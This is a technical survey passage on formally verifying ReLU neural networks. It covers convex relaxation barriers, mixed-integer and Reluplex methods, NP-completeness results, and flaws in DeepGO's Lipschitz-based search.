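The method decides every claim whose threshold is more than δ from the true maximum v. If the claim that the maximum is at most c is undecided when the method stops, then A_k ≤ c < U_k. Since v lies between the same two bounds, which are at most δ apart, v is within δ of c. Whether the method decides a claim with a threshold within δ of v depends on where the bounds fall. For example, the threshold in f(x) ≤ 0.499 is also that close, but the attained value of 0.5 refutes the claim.

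For a classifier, this affects borderline images. If allowed perturbations can reduce the gap between the correct label's score and the next highest score to 0.005 but no further, the network is robust at that image, but a verifier with a tolerance of 0.01 may be unable to confirm it.

A result can also look more precise than it is when its tolerance applies to something other than the gap between certified and attained bounds. Zhang and colleagues search for how far an input can move before its label might change. They increase the radius ε if CROWN proves that the label can't change within that radius, reduce it if not, and stop when the search meets a given tolerance. This finds, within that tolerance, the largest radius that CROWN can certify, which may be much smaller than the largest safe radius.

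The tent function gives an extreme case when the claim is that f(x) < 0.6 for all inputs within ε of 0.5. The sum entering the neuron ranges from -ε to ε, so CROWN's rule sets the slope to 1, and the upper bound becomes 1 - x, which is at most 0.5 + ε. The proof succeeds only when ε is less than 0.1. The search will therefore converge to 0.1, to as many decimal places as the user wants, even though the claim is true at every radius.

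### The convex relaxation barrier

The triangle relaxation closes the gap caused by a bad slope on the tent function, but on other functions it leaves a gap that further computation with the same triangles cannot close.

A simple case is the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1, which a network can compute with one hidden neuron:

max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + ReLU(x_1 - x_2).

The true maximum is 1. The difference x_1 - x_2 ranges from -1 to 1, so the upper side of the triangle is (x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2. When x_1 = x_2 = 1, the neuron outputs 0, but the triangle allows it to output up to 0.5, so the certified bound is 1.5. Solving the linear program more accurately does not improve this bound. Rewriting the network doesn't solve the problem either, because Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network for this function has exact triangle bounds on every box.

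*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that this limit applies to a family of methods. Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly all replace each ReLU separately with a convex region, and the triangle is the smallest such region, so their bounds can be no better than those of the triangle linear program. The paper also proved that exactly the same limit applies to methods that solve the problem's mathematical dual, which other researchers had used to try to avoid it. These methods optimise a set of multipliers attached to the network's equations.

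They then measured how much the limit matters. They computed the best bounds the triangle can give by solving linear programs for the highest and lowest sum entering every hidden neuron. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time. Among other quantities, they bounded the robust error, the share of test images for which some change of at most ε per pixel leads to a wrong label. An attack gives a lower bound, because every image it succeeds on counts towards the error. A certified method gives an upper bound by proving that some images are safe. An exact solver with a one-hour time limit gave both.

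The following results are for networks that recognise handwritten digits. "Greedy" is a faster one-pass method by Wong and Kolter.

| Training | ε | Attack (lower bound) | Exact solver | Triangle (upper bound) | Greedy (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
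| To tighten the greedy bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network with ordinary training, the exact solver ran out of time on many images but still proved that the robust error is at most 48.67%. The best bound from the triangle relaxation was 65.70%, which is at least 17 percentage points too high. For the network trained on attacked images, the triangle bound is at least 27 points too high.

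These networks have only 200 hidden neurons, but even a method that runs on 10,000 may give bounds too loose to be useful at this size. The survey treats size as the main obstacle for one-sided methods, but how a network is trained matters at least as much. In the last row of the table, the triangle bound is within three points of the true value.

A gap between the bounds can come from a weak attack as well as a loose certified bound. The exact solver always finished on the network trained to tighten the greedy bound, so that network's true robust error is known. A second network, trained in the same way but for ε = 0.2, had a true robust error of 36.33%. The attack gave a lower bound of 33.85% and the triangle relaxation gave an upper bound of 37.50%, so about two-thirds of the gap came from the attack.

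That is a reason for caution about another result from Salman and colleagues. They compared the smallest successful change that an attack found with the largest change that a certified method could prove safe. On ten images of digits, the first was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the second unless training had tightened the bounds. Some of that difference may come from attacks missing smaller changes that would have succeeded.

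### Tighter relaxations

The barrier applies to methods that treat each neuron's ReLU on its own, so the obvious response is to consider more of the network at once. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) does this while still relaxing one neuron at a time. Its relaxation relates a neuron's output to each of the separate inputs that make up the sum entering the neuron, whereas the triangle relates the output only to the sum itself.

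For ReLU(x_1 - x_2) on the unit square, their formula gives two upper bounds, x_1 and 1 - x_2. The second implies that

x_2 + ReLU(x_1 - x_2) ≤ x_2 + 1 - x_2 = 1,

which is exact. The triangle misses this because it keeps only the difference x_1 - x_2, which is 0 both when the two inputs are 0.5 and when they are 1. With inputs of 0.5, an output of 0.5 would do no harm. With inputs of 1, it raises the bound to 1.5.

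A neuron with many inputs needs many of these inequalities, up to about 5 × 10^30 for 100 inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues add inequalities only as needed, rather than listing them all, by finding the one that a candidate solution violates most. This search takes time proportional to the number of inputs. The fast version of their method certified more images than the best possible triangle method.

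Multi-neuron relaxations, by contrast, enclose the outputs of several ReLUs in one convex region, which can exclude combinations of outputs that cannot occur together. The bound depends on which neurons are grouped. An early version, k-ReLU, groups only unstable neurons. The network for max(x_1, x_2) has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU gives the same bound of 1.5 as the triangle relaxation.

Joint regions also take a lot of computation for a whole network. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) therefore compute them for only a few neurons. They choose these neurons with rules that other verifiers use to decide which neuron to split into "on" and "off" cases, since these rules already identify the neurons whose triangles loosen the bounds most. On fully connected networks for handwritten digits, their method solved 49% more problems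 than the standard version of the verifier Marabou and took 17% less time.

### Limits of joint relaxations

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that enlarging the group of neurons does not always give exact bounds, even if the method treats every neuron in a layer jointly and finds the smallest possible convex region.

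A network with one input shows why. Let x range from -1 to 1, and let the first layer compute u_1 = ReLU(x) and u_2 = ReLU(-x). At least one of these is always 0, so the possible pairs form an L that runs from (1, 0) through (0, 0) to (0, 1). Suppose the later layers compute

|u_1 - 0.5| + |u_2 - 0.5|.

The term with u = 0 contributes 0.5, so the output is never below 0.5. But any convex region that contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) also contains their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), where the output would be 0. A method that relaxes one layer at a time passes only the convex region on to the next layer, so it cannot certify a lower bound above 0. If the final weights were 1,000 times larger, the error would be 500 instead of 0.5.

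Relaxing all the layers in this example together would remove the error, but the error can return in deeper networks if a method jointly relaxes only a fixed share of the layers, such as 90%. For any share below 100%, Mao and colleagues construct a network with an arbitrarily large error by inserting layers that copy their inputs until the important layers are too far apart for the method to relax together. Relaxing every layer jointly gives exact bounds, but it requires finding the smallest convex region for the entire network, which is no easier than the original verification problem.

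This "universal convex barrier" is a worst-case result. Every convex relaxation of this kind is inexact for some network, but it may be exact for many others. Mao and colleagues show that one can rewrite any network, with extra neurons that carry the input forward, so that the best joint relaxation, applied layer by layer, becomes exact. No rewriting makes the triangle relaxation exact, even for max(x_1, x_2). They concede that computing the best joint relaxation for the rewritten network may be intractable.

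### Whether splitting the input restores exactness

In the L example, cutting the input range at x = 0 solves the problem. The pairs lie on one arm of the L when x is positive and on the other when x is negative. Each arm is a straight line and therefore convex, so the region no longer includes (0.5, 0.5), and the certified lower bound on each half is 0.5.

Mao and colleagues prove this in general. If each piece is a convex shape with flat sides and stays convex as it passes through the layers, the best layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds on every piece. A ReLU network always has a finite set of such pieces, because cutting the input region along the boundaries where neurons switch on or off produces one.

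The number of pieces depends on the relaxation. Mao and colleagues count activation patterns, the combinations of "on" and "off" neurons that occur somewhere in the region. They argue that methods that relax neurons one at a time need at least one piece per pattern, while multi-neuron methods never need more than that and may need far fewer. The claim about single-neuron methods is better read as one about hard cases, since it fails for the tent function, which has two patterns but on which the triangle relaxation is exact without cutting the region.

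The shape of the pieces matters too. For max(x_1, x_2), a cut along the diagonal x_1 = x_2 leaves the neuron always on in one half and always off in the other, so the triangle's bound is exactly 1. But many verifiers that split the input cut it only into smaller boxes. Some box always contains the corner (1, 1), where the neuron switches between on and off, and if that box is a square of side h, the triangle's bound is 1 + h/2. No finite number of boxes makes the bound exact. Cutting along the diagonal amounts to splitting the neuron instead of the input, which is how most modern verifiers close the gap.

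Mao and colleagues show that intervals would also need infinitely many boxes to bound max(x_1, x_2) exactly. But on squares of side h, the interval bound is at most 1 + h, so 10,000 squares of side 0.01 are enough to certify that the maximum is at most 1.01. The bounds converge even though they never become exact, and a user who only needs to know that the output stays below 1.1 can use far fewer squares.

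## Why exact verification gets harder with more hidden neurons

Splitting a neuron into its "on" and "off" cases removes the error of the triangle relaxation, because the neuron is linear in each case. The tent function f(x) = x - 2 ReLU(x - 0.5) has one unstable neuron, so splitting it gives two easy problems. Each further unstable neuron can double the number of problems. Exact methods differ mainly in how many of these problems they skip.

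### The mixed-integer encoding

One approach hands the cases to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer program asks for the largest value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, where some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable neuron one extra variable a, which is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. If the sum z entering the neuron lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the neuron's output y must satisfy

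y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u a, y ≤ z - l(1 - a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

The two values of a correspond to the two cases of the ReLU. When a = 0, the third inequality forces y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. When a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, so y = z, and the first requires z ≥ 0.

In the tent function, z = x - 0.5. Setting a = 0 restricts x to at most 0.5, where f(x) = x, and setting a = 1 restricts x to at least 0.5, where f(x) = 1 - x. The maximum is 0.5 in both cases, so the solver finds the true maximum. It also finds the true maximum of 1 for max(x_1, x_2), where the triangle relaxation gave an upper bound of 1.5.

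If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities describe exactly the triangle. Solvers start from this relaxation and fix a to 0 or 1 only where necessary, which is a form of branch and bound.

A stable neuron needs no extra variable, since its output is either always 0 or always z. If every neuron is stable, the problem is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) makes the same point about networks with no non-linear functions.

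It therefore helps to prove as many neurons stable as possible before the search begins. Tjeng and colleagues first bound each neuron with intervals, then solve slower linear programs only for neurons that might still be either on or off. They also compute these bounds only over images near the one being verified. When they bounded the neurons over all possible images instead, the average number of cases the solver explored per image rose from about 2 to 650, and the average time rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, not counting an hour of one-off preparation.

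### How Reluplex avoids most splits

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced Reluplex, which builds on the simplex method for linear programs. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs the values that violate their bounds. Reluplex repairs violated ReLU constraints in the same way. It lets a neuron's input z and output y temporarily violate y = max(0, z), and it splits the neuron into two cases only after repairing the same pair five times.

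Suppose we want to know whether the tent function ever reaches 0.6. The values x = 0.6 and y = 0 give this output, but then z is 0.1, so y should also be 0.1. Correcting y lowers the output to 0.4. Raising x to 0.8 brings the output back to 0.6, but now y should be 0.3. Correcting y again would require raising x to 1.2, which is outside the input region.

A split would settle the question, because the output is at most 0.5 in both cases. Reluplex can avoid the split here by tightening the bounds on its variables as it runs. Since y is never negative, an output of at least 0.6 requires x to be at least 0.6, so z is at least 0.1 and the neuron must be on. The output is then 1 - x, which is at most 0.4, so the function never reaches 0.6.

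Deductions like this save a lot of work on larger networks. On the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons often fixed all the others. They also ran Gurobi, a commercial solver, on eight simple problems with a four-hour limit on each. Gurobi solved three in about a second and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, it timed out whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

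Reluplex still took a long time on harder questions. It needed about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits to prove one property of 41 ACAS Xu networks, and it timed out on four more. That is about 37,000 splits per network, a tiny fraction of the 2^300 possible combinations.

### Unstable neurons and total neurons

A network with k unstable neurons has at most 2^k activation patterns, or combinations of "on" and "off". Ten unstable neurons allow up to 1,024 patterns, and 50 allow up to about 10^15. Stable neurons make each linear program larger but add no patterns, so a network's total neuron count is a poor measure of how hard it is to verify.

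Tjeng and colleagues measured this on networks that recognise handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1:

| Network | Training | Hidden neurons | Unstable (average) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | To tighten a certified bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional | To tighten a certified bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | On attacked images | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
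| Two hidden layers | On attacked images | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| One hidden layer | To tighten a different certified bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The two small convolutional networks differ only in how they were trained, yet one took almost 40 times as long to verify as the other. The network with 500 neurons took nearly seven times as long as the one with 48,064, and the solver ran out of time on about 16% of its images.

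Those two networks have about the same number of unstable neurons, so that number does not explain everything either. Tjeng and colleagues also point to how many rival labels the solver can rule out before it starts searching. It ruled out about seven of the nine rivals on the network with 48,064 neurons and none on the network with 500.

The size of the input region matters too. Katz and colleagues tested whether one ACAS Xu network gave the same advice when its inputs changed slightly. Around one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove this for changes of up to 0.01, but about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. The network had 300 neurons both times. The second proof most likely took longer because a larger region leaves more of them unstable.

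### Verification is NP-complete

Complexity theory gives a strong reason to think that clever deductions can't keep the number of cases small on every network.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Verification is in NP if the question is whether some input violates the property, because a computer can check a proposed violation by running the network on that input. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, so NP would equal P, the class of problems that computers can solve quickly. Most researchers believe that the two classes are not equal.

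Katz and colleagues argued that verification is NP-complete by translating a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a neural network. A 3-SAT problem lists clauses such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute this clause as

1 - ReLU(1 - A - B - (1 - C)),

which is 1 if at least one of the three parts holds and 0 if none does. If the network adds up m clauses, its output reaches m only when all of them hold. A program that could always decide quickly whether the output reaches m would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

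The translation has to stop inputs from taking values such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that the neurons Katz and colleagues added for this purpose do not work, because every value from 0 to 1 passes their test. Sälzer and Lange suggest replacing them with a function f, the tent function with its sign reversed. Since f(x) is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1, requiring f(x) = 0 for each input leaves only true and false.

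Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof. A violating input might have too many digits to write down or check quickly, so they check the activation pattern instead. Once the pattern is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program.

Verification is NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. But it takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because a program can try every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. The same reasoning applies to unstable neurons once a verifier has identified the stable ones.

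### What the result means for converging methods

Ruan and colleagues gave a separate proof for the problem that DeepGO solves. Their network takes one input per variable, and the sign of the input represents true or false. For the clause "A or B or not C" it computes

-(ReLU(A) + ReLU(B) + ReLU(-C)),

which is negative if at least one part holds and 0 otherwise. The final number, w, is the largest of these values over all the clauses, so w is negative only if every clause holds.

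The printed proof contains a slip. It claims that the clauses are satisfiable exactly when w cannot reach 0, but w is always 0 when every input is 0. The correct condition is that w can go below 0. (Sälzer and Lange raise a different objection, that adding positive and negative numbers can confuse true with false. That seems not to apply here, since the network adds only non-negative numbers before it reverses the sign.)

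With the condition corrected, the construction also shows why computing converging bounds is hard. Let each input range from -1 to 1. If the clauses are satisfiable, some choice of 1 or -1 for each input makes w at most -1. Otherwise, w is 0 everywhere. A method that brings its certified and attained bounds within 0.9 of each other can tell the two cases apart, so it solves 3-SAT. Unless P = NP, no method with a useful tolerance is fast on every network, whether it splits neurons, splits the input region or runs the network at chosen points.

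Ruan and colleagues argue that DeepGO has an advantage over other tools because it is NP-complete in the number of inputs that may change, while the others are NP-complete in the number of hidden neurons, which is usually larger. But the construction in their proof turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with n inputs and 2n + m hidden neurons, so both numbers grow together. The proof therefore cannot show that adding neurons does not make verification harder when there are few inputs.

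### Few inputs and many neurons

Having few inputs does make exact verification easier for a shallow network. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs, each neuron switches between on and off along a straight line in the input plane, and the 1,000 lines cut the plane into regions. Inside each region, the activation pattern is fixed, so the network is linear.

The first line cuts the plane into two regions. The second can cross the first only once, so it adds at most two more. In general, the k-th line crosses the earlier ones at most k - 1 times, which divides it into at most k pieces, and each piece cuts one region in two. The total is at most

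1 + (1 + 2 + ... + 1,000) = 500,501.

The 1,000 neurons have 2^1000 conceivable patterns, a number with 302 digits, but at most 500,501 of them can occur. A computer could solve a small linear program for each pattern that can occur.

The advantage shrinks quickly as inputs are added. The limit is about 167 million regions with three inputs and about 2.4 × 10^19 with eight, the number of pixels that Ruan and colleagues let vary. With 1,000 inputs, all 2^1000 patterns can occur.

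Depth can remove the advantage even for a network with one input. Doubling the tent function gives g(x) = 2f(x), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying g to its own output gives a function with two peaks and four straight pieces, and each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Fifty copies need only 50 unstable neurons but produce 2^50 pieces, one for every possible activation pattern. The slopes also double in steepness with each copy, reaching 2^50, or about 10^15. This affects tools like DeepGO, because the number of runs they need depends on how steeply the output can change.

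*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification remains NP-complete for networks with four inputs and only four neurons in each layer. Its proof starts with a small network that imitates a step-by-step computation when it runs repeatedly on its own output. Stacking the repetitions gives one very deep network. Four numbers can describe a hard problem because each may have many digits. Limiting the number of inputs therefore does not make verification easy if the network's depth is unlimited.

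### The smallest adversarial change

Even a rough answer, such as a safe radius that is at least half the true one, can be hard to compute. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied the smallest change that alters a network's decision, measured by adding up the sizes of the changes to all the inputs. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n of the true value, where n is the number of hidden neurons. For n = 10,000, ln n is about 9.

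Their proof uses the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets from a given collection that together contain every element. In the simplest version of their network, each set has an input that is either 0 or 1, and each element has a hidden neuron. All the inputs start at 0, and changing one to 1 selects its set. The output becomes positive only when the selected sets contain every element. The fewest inputs that must change to make the output positive is therefore the size of the smallest cover, which other researchers had already shown to be hard to approximate.

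The factor may be some fraction of ln n when n counts hidden neurons, because n in the proof is the number of elements, and the version for inputs between 0 and 1 needs extra hidden neurons. The factor still grows without limit as networks get larger.

One-sided methods such as CROWN run in polynomial time on every network, so unless P = NP, the radius they certify must be far too small for some networks. Such networks may be rare in practice. On small networks that Reluplex could solve exactly, Weng and colleagues' fast methods came within a factor of two or three of the exact answer and ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

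### Network sizes before 2020

None of these theorems limits the size of network that a verifier can handle, and that size grew quickly in the field's first decade. According to Katz and colleagues, dedicated tools published by 2012 could handle only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex reached 300 neurons in 2017, but Weng and colleagues still considered it impractical for even a small classifier of handwritten digits.

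Tjeng and colleagues then applied their exact method to the network with 48,064 neurons and to another with 107,496. The limit of a few thousand hidden neurons that Huang and colleagues gave for exact methods in their revised 2020 survey was therefore already too low for some networks.

The larger network, with 107,496 neurons, classified small colour photographs, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the test images. But the network misclassified 73% of the images even without any changes to them, and those images need no search. The solver failed on about 1% of the images the network classified correctly, which is still a low rate. Tjeng and colleagues credit their success on large networks to the many neurons they could prove stable and the many rival labels they could rule out, so the same solver might fail on a network of that size with ordinary training.

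## Converging bounds from evaluating the network at chosen inputs

The converging tools of 2018, DeepGO and related methods, run the network at chosen inputs and combine the results with a limit on how fast the output can change between those inputs. This limit allows a finite set of tests to yield a proof.

### From a few runs to a bound everywhere

A function w is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number K for which

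|w(x) - w(y)| ≤ K |x - y|

for every pair of inputs x and y in the region. Any such K is a Lipschitz constant of w. The tent function f(x) = x - 2 ReLU(x - 0.5) rises and falls with slope 1, so K = 1 is valid for f, and so is any larger number.

Once K is known, each run also bounds the output at nearby inputs. For example, since f(0) = 0, K = 2 implies that f(0.1) lies between -0.2 and 0.2. Running f at 51 evenly spaced inputs from 0 to 1 bounds the output on the whole interval, because every other input there is within 0.01 of one of the 51, so its output is within 0.02 of a known value.

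The number of neurons doesn't appear in this argument, which is why Ruan and colleagues say that DeepGO's performance does not depend on the size of the network. But the argument requires a valid K, which the size of the network can affect.

### Where the constant comes from

The standard way to get a valid K is to compute it from the weights. Each layer has its own Lipschitz constant, and the product of these constants is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. A ReLU never changes faster than its input, so its constant is 1. The constant of a linear layer is the norm of its weight matrix, which measures how much the matrix can stretch its input. Ruan and colleagues derive similar constants for layers with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, so DeepGO can handle networks that Reluplex cannot encode.

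Constants computed this way are often much too large. In the tent function, x reaches the output directly with weight 1 and through the neuron with weight 2, so the computed constant is K = 1 + 2 = 3. But the slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value, because the two contributions have opposite signs.

The error multiplies with depth. Ten copies of the doubled tent function, 2f(x), applied one after another have a steepest slope of 2^10 = 1,024. But the weights of each copy give K = 6, and multiplying these constants gives 6^10, or about 60 million. A search that uses this product as K may need tens of thousands of times as many runs as one that uses the true value.

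Computing K over only the input region can give a smaller value. If x ranges from 0 to 0.4, the tent function's neuron is always off, so f(x) = x and K = 1. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) suggests estimating K with tools such as CROWN or Fast-Lip, which comes from the same paper as Fast-Lin. These tools must work through the network's neurons, as any one-sided method does. If they return a loose K, the search still converges, but slowly.

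With several inputs, K also depends on how one measures distance. Suppose the output is the sum of 196 pixel values. If distance means the largest change to any pixel, K is 196, since changing every pixel by 0.1 changes the output by 19.6. If distance means the sum of the absolute changes, K is 1, and for ordinary Euclidean distance it is 14.

### DeepGO's sawtooth

DeepGO's basic algorithm finds the minimum of a function w of one input. To find a maximum, it minimises -w.

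Each run at an input y gives a lower bound on w everywhere, namely w(y) - K|x - y|. The graph of this bound is an upside-down V with its tip at the known output. Taking the highest of these bounds at each x gives a sawtooth that never rises above w. Between neighbouring runs at p and q, the sawtooth reaches its lowest point at

x = (p + q)/2 - (w(q) - w(p))/(2K),

where its height is

z = (w(p) + w(q))/2 - K(q - p)/2.

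The lowest point of the sawtooth is the certified bound on the minimum, and the lowest output seen so far is the attained bound. DeepGO next runs the network at the input where the sawtooth is lowest, because the certified bound cannot improve until that point rises. It stops when the two bounds differ by at most a tolerance ε.

For the tent function with K = 2, the search begins as follows:

| Input | Output | Certified minimum | Attained minimum |
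|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | -1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | -0.25 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.125 | -0.25 | 0 |
| 0.875 | 0.125 | -0.0625 | 0 |

Each run replaces one tooth with two smaller ones, whose tips are both halfway in height between the old tip and the new output. The run at 0.5 therefore raises the bound from -1 to (-1 + 0.5)/2 = -0.25, with the new tips at 0.125 and 0.875. The run at 0.125 raises only the first of these, so the certified bound stays at -0.25 until DeepGO also runs the network at 0.875.

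Eight more runs bring the certified bound to about -0.004. The search thus meets a tolerance of 0.01 after 13 runs, whereas evenly spaced inputs would take 51. It needs fewer runs because it stops sampling parts of the region once they are known not to contain the minimum. For example, one run at about 0.22 raises the sawtooth to at least 0.08 between 0.125 and 0.5. Since f has already reached 0 elsewhere, the search never returns to that interval.

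A larger K slows the search. The first three runs prove that the minimum is exactly 0 when K = 1, but only that it is at least -24.75 when K = 100.

The tie at -0.25 contradicts Ruan and colleagues' claim, in their convergence proof, that every run strictly raises the certified bound. They then argue that a rising sequence that never exceeds the true minimum must converge to it, which does not follow because the sequence could converge to a lower value.

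If K is valid, the algorithm does converge, but for a different reason. As long as the gap is greater than ε, the tip of the lowest tooth is more than ε below the outputs on either side of it. The sides of the tooth have slope K, so the tip is more than ε/K from every input already tried. An interval of length b - a can hold only about K(b - a)/ε inputs that far apart. For the tent function with K = 2 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 200 runs, far more than the 13 the search needed.

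### The cost of more inputs

For networks with several inputs, Ruan and colleagues nest one search inside another. With two inputs,

min w(x_1, x_2) = min over x_1 of (min over x_2 of w(x_1, x_2)).

The outer search tries different values of x_1. For each value, such as 0.5, an inner search holds x_1 fixed and finds the lowest output over all x_2. A third input would add another search inside the inner one.

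If each search needs 10 runs, varying two inputs takes 100 runs and varying eight takes 10^8, or about 28 hours at 1,000 runs per second. Varying all 196 pixels of a 14 × 14 image would take 10^196 runs. Ruan and colleagues also describe a version that keeps all the searches open and always continues the most promising one. This can reduce the number of runs, but the problem is NP-complete in the number of varying inputs, so probably no method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

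Errors also accumulate, because the outer search relies on inner answers that may each be off by ε. Ruan and colleagues show that these errors add rather than multiply, so with eight levels and a tolerance of 0.01 at each, the final answer could be off by up to 0.08.

### What DeepGO's experiments tested

In their first experiment, Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with Reluplex and with Sherlock, which alternates between local search and a mixed-integer solver. The task was to find the output range of each of six networks with two inputs, to a tolerance of 0.01.

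| Hidden layers | Neurons | Sherlock | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | timeout | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | timeout | 5.3 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 7 min 58 s | timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 9 min 48 s | timeout | 15.1 s |

DeepGO was 36 times faster than Sherlock on average, but nearly all of that advantage comes from the last two networks. On the other four, DeepGO was about twice as fast.

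Ruan and colleagues copied the other two tools' times from Sherlock's paper instead of running the tools themselves. Those times were measured on a 23-core workstation, while DeepGO ran on a laptop, so the hardware favours the older tools. But Ruan and colleagues also trained their own six networks on Sherlock's data, so the tools apparently verified different networks.

The times support the claim that the number of neurons has little effect on DeepGO's speed, since it was faster on 1,000 neurons than on 500. It was slowest on a network with only 250 neurons but six layers, perhaps because depth made the output steeper. The networks had only two inputs, so the experiment did not test DeepGO's main weakness, which is handling many inputs.

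The second experiment used seven networks that classify handwritten digits, with 5 to 19 layers each. Ruan and colleagues shrank the images to 14 × 14 pixels and chose four patches of eight pixels. For each of 20 images, they let the pixels in one patch take any value and computed the range of the network's confidence in the correct digit. One result was the range of 74.36% to 99.98% for a handwritten 0. For an image of a 9, the range was 94.2% to 100% on one network and 1.8% to 100% on another. No network was safe on every image and patch.

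Seven networks, 20 images and four patches make 560 ranges, and each range needs two searches, one for each end. At 10 runs per pixel, that would be about 10^11 runs. Ruan and colleagues do not report how long this took, but a laptop probably used far fewer runs per pixel. Five per pixel would reduce each search to about 390,000 runs. That is plausible if K was small, so it matters how DeepGO chose K.

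The tolerance in this experiment was 0.05, and Ruan and colleagues do not say whether it applied to the final answer or to each of the eight nested searches. If it applied to each search, the errors could add up to 0.4. The true minimum for the handwritten 0 could then be as low as 34%, which is too low to prove that the label stays the same. The actual error may well have been much smaller.

Neither experiment involved "millions of neurons", the scale at which Ruan and colleagues claim DeepGO works in a table comparing it with other tools. The largest network whose size they report had 1,000 neurons. The digit classifiers were probably larger, but a layer that takes a 14 × 14 image as input has at most about 196 neurons per filter, so a million neurons would require over 5,000 filters. In their conclusion, Ruan and colleagues list large ImageNet models as future work.

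### Estimating the constant from samples

Because a large K makes the search slow, Ruan and colleagues propose updating it as the search goes on. If y_0, y_1, y_2 and so on are the inputs run so far, in increasing order, the new value is

K = η × the largest |w(y_j) - w(y_{j-1})| / (y_j - y_{j-1}),

where η is a safety factor greater than 1. In words, DeepGO takes the steepest slope between neighbouring runs and adds a margin.

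On the tent function, this can fail immediately. The first two runs, at 0 and 1, both give 0, so the slope between them is 0 and K = 0 for any η. The upper bound on f is then a flat line at 0, so the certified and attained maxima are both 0. The search stops and reports a maximum of 0, although the true maximum is 0.5.

A program could avoid this by starting with a larger K and limiting how far K can fall. But no starting rule fixes the underlying problem, because the slope between two samples is only the function's average slope over that interval, and the function can be much steeper inside it. Suppose three more ReLU neurons add a downward spike to the tent function at x = 0.3, with a width of 0.001 and a depth of 1. The true minimum is now -0.7, and the smallest valid K is 2,001. If the search for the minimum starts with K = 2 and uses η = 2 after that, it runs the network at the same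 13 inputs as before, none of which is inside the spike. The slopes between neighbours are all 1 or -1, so the estimate stays at K = 2, and the search wrongly certifies a minimum of about -0.004.

The samples never fill the whole region. The search stops after a finite number of runs, and even without a stopping rule it would permanently skip stretches such as the one between 0.125 and 0.5. Ruan and colleagues' argument that the update does not affect convergence relies on the samples eventually filling the region, at which point the estimate would exceed the true constant.

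DeepGO's successor, DeepAgn, has the same problem. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues present it in *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023). DeepAgn also handles recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. They correct the DeepGO paper's one-sided error definition, so that each reported bound must lie within ε of the true one on either side, but they keep the formula for K.

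They also tested the effect of a wrong K. With K = 0.1, DeepAgn reported a false safe radius. With K at 1 or more, it found the correct radius, and larger values only made it slower. They could recognise the error here by comparing different settings, but someone who verifies a new network with a sampled K has no such warning.

DeepAgn needs only the network's confidence scores, not its weights, which Zhang, Ruan and colleagues present as an advantage. But no method can prove a bound from scores alone, because any finite set of scores fits both a smooth function and one with a narrow spike between two of the inputs. Ruling out the spike requires a numerical limit on the slope, which has to come from the weights or from an assumption. Knowing that the network is Lipschitz continuous is not enough, because that guarantees only that some limit K exists and does not give its value.

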